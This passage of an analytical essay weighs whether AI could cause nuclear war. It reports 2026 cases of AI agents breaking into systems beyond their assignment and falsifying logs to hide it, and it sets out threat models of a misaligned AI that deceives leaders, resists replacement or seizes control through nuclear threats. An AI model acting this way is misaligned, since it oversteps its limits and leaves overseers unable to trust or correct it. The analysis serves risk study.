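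The protection also weakens at certain times. Early in an apparent ICBM attack, the United States has only satellite data. In a conventional war, fighting or cyberattacks might disable one kind of sensor and leave leaders dependent on the other. A country with only one kind of sensor never has this protection.

Using the same AI model to interpret satellite and radar data could create a new weakness, since a flaw in the model could affect both. AI could also spot patterns that people miss. Specialists interviewed by Shaw and colleagues said greater confidence in attack warnings was one of the benefits they expected from new technology. Whether AI makes false warnings more or less likely therefore depends on how engineers build it into the network and what officers can check without it.

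Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes regular independent reviews of nuclear systems. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argues that earlier safety reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, such as that a system will behave largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. A review could usefully check whether a warning officer can still get an answer from a radar site without it passing through the suspect software, as NORAD's officers did in 1979.

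### From a capable hacker to a launch

An AI agent trying to launch an American missile would first have to reach networks that are separate from the public internet. It would then need the secret codes that make an order valid, and a way to send them in the right form over a channel the launch crews use. Finally, the crews would have to check the message and turn their keys.

The crews are a very strong barrier against an imperfect forgery, because a message that is nearly right doesn't match the codes in their safes, but they would probably be the weakest of these barriers against a perfect one, since they would have little reason to question it. The main protection is therefore the secrecy of the codes and the separation of the networks. The agent could not get a code through hacking skill alone if nobody had stored it on a computer the agent could reach.

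Keeping a computer system off the internet does not guarantee its security. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet only had to break machines, whereas an intruder trying to cause a nuclear launch would have to produce a secret code and get several people to take part in what they believed was a lawful order.

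Schneider reaches a similar view of American command centers. They are few and have few links to the rest of the network, so the whole system is fragile if one is lost. Governments accept this fragility because the same design makes it harder for a rogue officer to launch a weapon. She judges the command centers to be the hardest targets for a cyberattack and the ones where success would be most dangerous. The danger she describes is that an attacker who could stop an enemy from retaliating might be tempted to strike first. Her worst case for the weapons themselves is that they fail to work, so neither scenario involves an intruder firing the other side's missiles.

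This assessment applies best to the United States, because outsiders know much less about how other nuclear states protect their codes and networks.

### Disruption that looks like an attack

Disrupting a warning or communications system is much easier to imagine than sending a launch order. An intruder would only have to make something stop working, without secret codes or cooperation from launch crews. The victim might then mistake the failure for the start of an attack, since an enemy planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to disable these systems first.

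Something like this happened by accident on November 24, 1961. The headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and missiles, lost contact with both NORAD and the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Bomber crews ran to their planes and prepared to take off. A bomber already flying near Thule then reported that the base was still there. The communications lines were supposed to follow separate routes, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

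A later failure caused much less alarm. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off launch officers in Wyoming from normal contact with fifty ICBMs for most of an hour. The United States did not prepare for war, though the incident led officials to ask whether a hacker could cause a similar failure. The two cases differ in scale, but the political situation probably mattered too. American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in Berlin only a month before the 1961 failure, while nobody expected a Russian attack in 2010.

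Researchers disagree about how dangerous disruption would be. Many specialists in nuclear strategy expect it to increase the pressure to fire first, especially on a state that might lose its small arsenal. North Korea, for example, threatens in its 2022 nuclear law to strike preemptively if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. Schneider, however, reports that studies using historical data, wargames and survey experiments have found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises, and that such operations have sometimes helped to calm crises.

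The evidence shows that states do not automatically respond to hacking with force, which counts against scenarios in which any intrusion leads quickly to war. But it comes largely from less extreme situations than a state losing its missile warning during a war with a nuclear power. In such a war, an attacker trying to win a conventional battle could damage the enemy's nuclear warning without intending to, because many satellites and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

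Losing a warning system also isn't proof that missiles are on their way. The United States could wait because it has submarines at sea, but a state that feared losing its whole arsenal in one attack would find waiting much harder. Disruption is therefore most dangerous when it affects a state with vulnerable weapons that is already at war. An AI agent that only caused disruption in peacetime would be unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself.

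### What AI agents broke into in 2026

In 2026, AI agents entered several computer systems without authorization. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

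The UK government's AI Security Institute saw related behavior on a simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

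These results are good evidence that AI agents can get into ordinary organizations and sometimes go beyond what their operators intended. That makes one part of the nuclear pathway more plausible, because an agent would not need orders from a hostile state to attack a system it was never meant to touch. However, the real targets were civilian organizations, and no agent had to cross into a separate military network, obtain a launch code, or get officers to turn keys. No laboratory or institute has published a test of an AI agent against a nuclear command system, and a government that ran one would probably keep the result secret.

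The falsified logs may be more relevant to nuclear risk than the number of agents involved. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military system by mistake and falsified the logs to hide it, China would have to work out whether the American government had ordered the intrusion. The United States might not know what had happened either. For this to start a war, China would have to respond violently before finding out more, but the agent wouldn't have to reach any weapons or want a war.

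Specialists have not worked out in much detail how that last step would happen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war. He expects military AI to make repeated fatal mistakes and wants governments to study such scenarios before a catastrophe forces them to.

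### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

American and Chinese experts have been discussing this problem since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Such "Track II" talks bring together scholars and former officials, who can propose ideas but can't commit their governments. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026.

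Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang proposed red lines against letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries could not use the same words for very different levels of autonomy.

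Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, had suggested a stricter rule in an earlier exchange from the same dialogue. In his reply to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he called for both countries to pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. This pledge would also forbid a general from ordering an attack that used AI, which a rule that only humans may start an attack would still allow. The victim might find such an attack just as alarming as one started by AI.

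Neither rule would be easy to verify. Kahl himself notes that the same AI software can serve military and civilian purposes, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether a military system contains AI. Checking whether a person had approved a particular cyberattack would be harder still. A pledge also can't restrain a misaligned AI directly, though it could give governments a reason to control their own agents more tightly. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, so it wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

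Kahl's less ambitious suggestions may be more useful in the short term. He proposed that the two countries agree on a list of incident types, standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system does something unintended, and ways to verify that an official message is not an AI forgery. These measures would make an incident easier to explain, though they would not prevent one. Neither government had formally adopted the September proposals when BOL News reported on them that month.

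The experts warned that an AI attack on a nuclear command network might leave either government with only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. That could happen if the attack blinded a warning system during a crisis, or if automated defenses started striking back at each other, but most intrusions would leave more time. A government that finds an unknown program in its network when there is no crisis can investigate for weeks.

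### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have since agreed to build a communication channel for AI incidents, but it isn't clear whether it is operating yet. On September 25, 2026, after Donald Trump met with Xi Jinping, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date. It also didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what information the countries would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

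Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described plans for the channel again on November 10, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was operational. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both accounts. No written statement from the meeting included the understanding, so there is no agreed text to show whether it covers cyberattacks or the interpretation of warnings.

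For nuclear risk, what matters most is how quickly a report would reach someone who could act on it. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly go to both countries' leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. These staff could explain a strange intrusion over several days, but would probably be too slow if missiles seemed to be in the air.

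Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Without such a requirement, the US government might first learn from a Chinese complaint that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese military network.

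## What an AI would gain or lose from a nuclear war

A misaligned AI that could deceive a leader or corrupt a warning would still need a reason to do it. Arguments about its motive usually start from how a war could help the AI achieve some other goal.

An AI could come into conflict with people without hating them. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if the AI keeps running and controls more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. People can switch an AI off, retrain it or take its resources away, so an AI with a goal they didn't intend might treat them as an obstacle.

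A nuclear war might kill the people who would shut an AI down, leave governments too weak to control it, or destroy a rival AI. But an AI that wants to keep running would also lose much of what it needs to do so.

### What an AI needs from people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. It would need people to operate the power plants on its electricity grid and to make and replace countless parts. Its specialized chips would last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step, spread across several continents. Much of the necessary knowledge is in workers' heads.

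A nuclear war would leave many people alive, and some of them could in principle repair power lines. But unlike a plague, it would also destroy equipment. The world's largest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, about 30 miles from the Pentagon. Most of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. A data center that escaped the explosions would probably lose its grid connection and fall back on diesel generators, which typically have enough fuel for a few days at most. Survivors would probably use any electricity they had for water pumps and hospitals.

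An AI running on today's infrastructure would lose almost everything in a large war between the United States and Russia or China. This gives an AI that has long-term goals and understands its situation a very strong reason not to start one. The reason is weaker if the AI doesn't need to survive, has its own supplies, or expects the war to stay small.

### Aims that end before the electricity does

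Developers often train AI systems on tasks that end after minutes or hours, and a system with such a short-term goal might ignore everything that came later. An AI told to win a conflict by Friday, for example, may not need electricity on Saturday. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more readily when the game had a deadline after which nothing counted. This is a mild illustration of the problem, but a game really does end at its deadline, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat a real crisis the same way.

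An AI that expected its developers to replace it would also have less to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that it gave itself a 1 percent chance of reaching its goal if it was replaced and a 5 percent chance in the chaos after a nuclear war. It would prefer the war, even though it expected to fail either way. It would resemble Kahn's "desperate" third nation, which is already losing a war and tries to draw a great power into it.

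This scenario is unlikely for two reasons. Developers can switch a model off much faster than anyone could deceive a government into a nuclear war, so the AI would have to start the deception long before it was desperate. And an AI with enough access to deceive a government could probably copy itself to other computers instead, which would be easier and wouldn't endanger the copies.

An AI could also start a war by misjudging the consequences. It might expect a quick surrender, or fail to understand how much its own hardware depends on foreign factories. The dependence argument gives a reason why a war would be a mistake for most AI systems, but a system could still make that mistake.

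### An AI with its own supplies

AI's dependence on humans might not last. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI," a population of AI systems with their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots. Her test is whether these systems could maintain themselves, keep their power plants running and continue growing if a plague one day killed all humans.

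An AI could pass that test and still not survive a nuclear war, because the plague in Cotra's example leaves every factory standing. To survive a war, the AI would need facilities that were spread out, protected or unknown to anyone with missiles. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an internet forum post, similarly argues that an AI would need secret data centers and robots able to survive retaliation, and that its robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. The post's guess is that building this might take around a year, with chip plants the main difficulty, though it acknowledges that hiding it could be hard.

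A reader commented on AI Impacts that its argument leaves out how an AI would solve the supply problem if it wanted to. An AI might not have to replace the whole economy before a war. A store of chips, a protected power source and enough robots to build more robots might be sufficient, and some survivors might work for it in exchange for food or medicine. This is a fair objection to the claim that an AI could never do without today's economy, but the AI would still have to build a great deal, probably in secret, before a war would make sense.

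An AI that already controlled mines, factories and an army of robots would also have less need for a war. It would have considerable power over governments, and nuclear weapons would be among the few things that could take that power away. The forum post itself suggests that gaining power in other countries may be more productive than fighting a war.

### A war that stays limited

An AI might gain from a war far from its own servers, such as one that destroyed a rival's data centers or kept two governments too busy to regulate AI. Most of its infrastructure could survive a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, for example. It might also gain influence if frightened governments gave it military work.

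The same war could easily have the opposite effect. Governments might take over data centers, cut international networks, or investigate who had provoked the war. The AI would also have to predict how far the fighting would spread, which governments with decades of experience have not learned to do reliably. Nuclear use usually stayed limited in Keay's simulations, but an AI that relied on this would be risking its existence on models of a kind of war that has never happened. Location matters too, because a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of advanced chips even if it began as a limited one.

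These exceptions make it unsafe to assume that every misaligned AI would avoid nuclear war, but each describes an unusual AI, one that has a very short time horizon, is close to defeat, does not depend on the human economy, or is confident that it can control how a war develops.

### What RAND tested

The most direct study of whether AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American think tank, published in May 2025. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They then tried to disprove it by examining three means of killing people: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate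 overheating of the climate.

RAND researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they considered three ways AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately make AI part of the decision. An AI could deceive decision-makers, either with "soft" disinformation about an adversary or with "hard" falsified technical data. Or it could take unauthorized control, probably through computer networks, in a future when safeguards were weak. Despite the article's title, the researchers analyzed scenarios rather than having players act them out.

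Vermeer and his colleagues "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. This finding is about extinction and does not rule out an AI causing a nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a critical reply from a Dutch nonprofit, points out that their RAND report treats deception and unauthorized control as serious risks. On the Observatory's reading, the only reason the report doesn't call these risks existential is that Vermeer and his colleagues consider a single nuclear winter unlikely to kill everyone. Their conclusion therefore rests more on the physical effects of the weapons than on the strength of the command systems.

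The study lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of the three means. An AI that only wanted to cause a nuclear war would need less, as the second column shows.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Would an AI need it to cause a nuclear war? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing human extinction | No; a narrower aim or a serious error could be enough |
| Control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch | No, if it could deceive the people who have that control |
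| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Only if it wanted to survive the war |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Usually, unless a government had given it authority to launch |

An AI would have to meet every one of the requirements to wipe out humanity, which is a good reason to doubt that it could. The requirements are a much weaker reason to doubt that it could cause a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

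RAND's nuclear finding is more credible because its method could also produce alarming answers. The researchers could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They called the climate scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis," because industry could make gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. They found nuclear war the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Still, the three researchers could have missed a scenario, and the word "conclusively" in their hypothesis made it hard to disprove.

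### How much the arsenals could destroy

Vermeer's argument about nuclear weapons generously assumes that the AI somehow launches every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists counted only about 9,600 in military stockpiles in 2025, with roughly 3,900 of those deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. Warheads outside these stockpiles were retired and waiting to be dismantled.

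Even 12,000 warheads could not hit everyone directly. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometers. A 100-kiloton warhead, several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, destroys most houses within about three kilometers, or roughly 30 square kilometers. An attacker would aim at cities, so the share of people killed would be far higher than the share of land hit, but billions of people would still be outside the range of the blast and fire.

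Fallout would reach many of them, but Vermeer writes that there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so after two days it is about one hundredth of its level at one hour. People who could shelter for a few weeks would have a much better chance of surviving, though some ground would remain contaminated for years.

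The greatest danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet. Large fires could lift the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. It could stay there for years and block part of the sunlight, which would shorten growing seasons and reduce harvests worldwide.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on food supplies. The table gives three of their six main cases, with soot in millions of metric tons.

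| War | Weapons | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | About 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | About 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | About 5.3 billion |

In each case, famine would kill many times more people than the explosions. But the estimates assume that countries stop trading food and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. They also assume that the weapons hit places with plenty to burn and that the fires produce a great deal of soot, most of which rises high enough to last. The largest case uses more warheads than all nuclear states together have deployed today.

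Researchers disagree most about the amount of soot. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so there was no nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other scientists who had predicted severe cooling replied that the simulation had started with too little fuel and stopped too early. A team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and nobody was able to measure where the soot went when Hiroshima and Nagasaki burned.

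The physicist Max Tegmark accepts the more alarming estimates. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he argues that no country should have more than 200 nuclear weapons, because that many is at or above the threshold for a catastrophic cold spell. If the Los Alamos simulations are right, the threshold is considerably higher. His threshold is also for a catastrophe, which is much less severe than extinction.

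### From billions of deaths to extinction

Xia and colleagues' worst case would still leave a billion or more people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He notes that an event that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To reduce today's population to 8,000, a war would have to kill 99.9999 percent of it. It would have to reach people in places such as New Zealand, which have no obvious nuclear targets and could feed themselves better than most.

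In Scientific American, Vermeer also compares nuclear war with the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. He writes that an AI could detonate its weapons over the most fuel-dense places on Earth and still produce less ash than the impact did. This is almost certainly true, since some estimates of the soot from the impact are about a hundred times the 150 million tons in the worst case above. But the impact killed nearly every land animal much larger than a dog, so producing less ash doesn't prove that people would survive. Stronger reasons to expect survival are that people can store food, grow it indoors, fish, and move to where conditions are better.

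Nuclear weapons could contribute indirectly to extinction without being able to cause it alone. The RAND report notes that a smaller and poorer population would be less able to withstand the next disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the war itself. According to The Sociable, the researchers also thought a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if an attacker followed it with nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers.

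RAND's qualifier "existing constraints" applies here too. The claim that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone seems well supported for the arsenals of 2026, even on pessimistic estimates of nuclear winter, but a return to the roughly 70,000 warheads of the 1980s would weaken it.

Nuclear war would be a poor way for an AI to wipe out humanity. It would wreck the industry the AI relied on and leave many survivors, some of them with weapons and good reason to destroy any remaining computers.

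### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule, and an AI might not either. It would have to show enough strength, and disable enough of its opponents' ability to resist, that the rest surrendered. Once in control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in 8,000.

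This is a convincing criticism of RAND's headline conclusion. A study of whether AI can kill everyone directly can't show that AI poses no extinction risk if losing control might lead to extinction more slowly. One reader of the reply defended RAND by saying it had deliberately chosen a narrow scope. That's true of the report, but a title such as "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" leads readers to expect an answer to the wider question.

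Rotterdam is weaker evidence about what an AI could do, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, had threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and could occupy the country after it surrendered. Even then, the Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war from there. Bombing has also often failed to produce surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians, but Britain kept fighting. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, but historians still argue about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed.

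An AI that tried to rule through nuclear threats, as the computer does in *Colossus*, would need to control some weapons or convince people that it did. It would have to state a demand and make people believe that it would carry out the threat if they refused, but not if they obeyed. An AI could gain more from this than from a war, since its power plants and chip factories would survive as long as nobody defied it.

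The dependence argument makes such a threat less credible, because carrying it out would probably destroy the AI. Human leaders have the same problem when they threaten another nuclear state. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states had been no better than others at forcing opponents to give something up. They consider the weapons much more useful for deterring attack. By analogy, an AI could more easily enforce a demand to be left running than a demand that people hand over their factories. People might more readily believe a threat from an AI that plainly didn't care about its own survival, but such an AI would also have less reason to keep its side of a bargain.

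Making a threat would also reveal the AI. RAND's fourth requirement includes avoiding detection, which the AI could no longer do once it issued a demand. Governments could then disconnect its data centers, replace the launch codes and send officers to guard the weapons, so an AI that was bluffing would have alerted them for nothing.

The Observatory also describes ways of gaining power without weapons. An AI might manipulate public opinion through traditional and social media until few people resisted, or steal money from banks to hire people. These methods seem more promising for an AI seeking control, because they keep the economy working and can be done in secret. They are a reason to worry about AI, but they also suggest that it would have less need for a nuclear war.

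Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so AI systems may be getting closer to this capability.

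### Options that nobody can list

The Observatory also objects to RAND's choice of scenarios. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It doubts RAND's method because the researchers were trying to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves.

RAND's list is certainly incomplete, which is a real weakness for the general question of extinction. But the same objection would apply to a list of thirty scenarios or to any future study, however careful, so it can't show that this analysis is worse than another. It also applies to the Observatory's own argument. If people can't predict what a more capable system would do, they can't be confident that it would seize control by a show of strength, or that it would want control at all.

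The objection is much weaker against RAND's finding on nuclear weapons, which rests mainly on physical limits. A very intelligent AI might find a route into a command system that no specialist had imagined, but it couldn't detonate more warheads than exist. It would have to build more weapons or add another method of killing. Either would take time and materials, and people might notice.

This argument is stronger where an AI would have to outwit people. The claim that an AI could not deceive an officer or enter a network depends on someone having thought of the ways it might try, and specialists regularly overlook ways into their own systems.

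Researchers could test a narrower version of the objection. Before a security exercise on an ordinary computer network, experts could list every way they thought an AI agent might get in. Researchers could then count how often agents got in by a method not on the list. If this happened often, and more often with each new model, it would be a good reason to distrust expert lists of what AI can do to a command system. If it happened rarely, the lists would deserve more trust, at least for systems not much more capable than those tested.

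## Ways AI could raise the risk of war without aiming at it

Many nuclear analysts worry less about an AI having hostile goals than about how governments would react to AI. In 2017, RAND held three workshops where AI researchers and nuclear specialists discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the experts dismissed the "Hollywood nightmare" of a malevolent AI. They were more concerned that AI would help one state find another's missiles, or give leaders untrustworthy advice.

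Effects like these work through motives that leaders already have. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) lists reasons why a leader might use nuclear weapons first. AI could strengthen three of them: the belief that an attack is coming, the desire to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability, and the fear of losing weapons if they stay on the ground.

### Finding hidden missiles

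The United States, Russia and China protect their second-strike forces from increasingly accurate missiles by putting weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive because they are hard to find. AI could weaken that protection by sorting through satellite images, radar data and underwater sound much faster than human analysts can.

A government that feared losing its hidden weapons might send its launchers out of their bases, authorize field commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital, or plan to launch on warning. Each precaution makes retaliation more certain but also makes a mistaken war more likely. An enemy may mistake dispersal for preparation to attack. Delegation increases the number of people who could fire by mistake, and launch on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

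It is uncertain whether AI could make hidden weapons this vulnerable. Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives. A launcher that covers 10 kilometers in ten minutes could by then be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometers. After thirty minutes at the same speed, the area would be about 2,800 square kilometers.

Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to be confident of destroying one launcher with a ballistic missile that takes ten minutes to arrive. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work. Even if AI located the launchers, the attacker would therefore still have to base weapons close to them, where the other side would probably notice.

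American-led forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers from the air for weeks in 1991, but an official survey afterwards could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors have improved enormously since then. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy, especially small ones like North Korea's.

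Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI may be able to pick a faint signal out of the noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor. A submarine moving at just 10 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometers a day after its last detection. The search is easier if the submarines are noisy or have to pass through narrow straits, so some countries' submarines are more vulnerable than others.

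Experts still disagree about whether states could evade AI tracking. At one RAND workshop, a group dominated by nuclear specialists thought AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states would be able to fool the tracking software. Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could help states deceive an enemy's sensors as well as improve their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such tracking, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them.

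Tracking would also have to be nearly perfect to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 would be about half of 1 percent. Even if the chance of destroying each launcher were 99 percent, at least one would survive about 40 percent of the time.

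### Why belief can be enough

The owner of those fifty launchers, however, might fear that five survivors would be too few to get through the enemy's missile defenses, and so consider firing early. Serious doubt about whether enough launchers would survive could therefore lead a country to take dangerous precautions, even if its enemy lacked the near-certainty needed for a disarming strike to make sense.

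Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking an adversary's nuclear weapons can be destabilizing if the adversary merely thinks it works. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A state that knew its weapons were completely vulnerable might back down in a crisis, but a state that thought they would survive today and not next week would have a reason to use them.

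False beliefs of this kind are hard to correct. The stronger state could reassure its rival by revealing what its sensors miss, but that would help the rival hide. The stronger state could also be mistaken. A leader who trusts a tracking system too much might order a disarming strike that leaves the enemy with enough weapons to retaliate.

Russia's choices are some evidence that governments react to threats before anyone has shown they are real. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow once expected to rely on mobile missiles and give up its large silo-based ones. Fear that the United States could find the mobile missiles seems to have changed that, and Russia invested in a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, which it would probably have to launch during an attack or lose. China has since built hundreds of new silos, and the Pentagon believes it is moving toward launch on warning. But both governments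 have also worried for years about American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to AI, and no state has yet fired a nuclear weapon because it feared losing it.

AI could also make a weaker state more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if all its missiles stayed hidden and safe from attack. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* considers whether autonomous weapons could change the conventional balance so much that the losing side became more tempted to use nuclear weapons. This fits Keay's simulations, in which nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose a conventional war.

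### Attacking to stop a rival's lead

A state might start a war because it feared what a rival's AI would later be able to do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build AI more capable than people could create this fear. If AI systems sped up AI research, a small lead might quickly become a very large one. A state falling behind might expect the leader to gain the means to disarm it, and might prefer to fight while it still could.

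Political scientists call this a preventive war. The state in the lead would struggle to persuade its rival not to attack, because it could break any promise of restraint once it had gained the advantage. The two sides might also disagree about who was ahead, because intelligence agencies can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing tests measure it poorly. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

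A state's temptation to attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on what it expects to lose by waiting. Suppose the state values its present position at 100 and a nuclear war at zero. An attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project for good and otherwise changes nothing, unless it leads to nuclear war. The table shows how high the risk of nuclear war could be before attacking looked worse than waiting. The numbers are invented and don't include the other downsides of an attack.

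| Chance that the rival gets the lead | Value of the state's position if it does | Highest risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 20 | About 4% |
| 50% | 90 | About 3% |

The argument for preventive war applies only if a leader thinks a rival is likely to gain a lead in AI and that this lead would be close to ruinous for the leader's own country. A lead that only made the rival richer or somewhat better armed would not justify nearly as much risk.

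A state that attacked a rival's AI project would probably start with non-nuclear means. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe options ranging from covert sabotage to strikes on data centers. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging any state from trying to dominate the others. But the victim could misread an attack or retaliate. For example, missiles fired at data centers in northern Virginia would also be heading toward the Pentagon.

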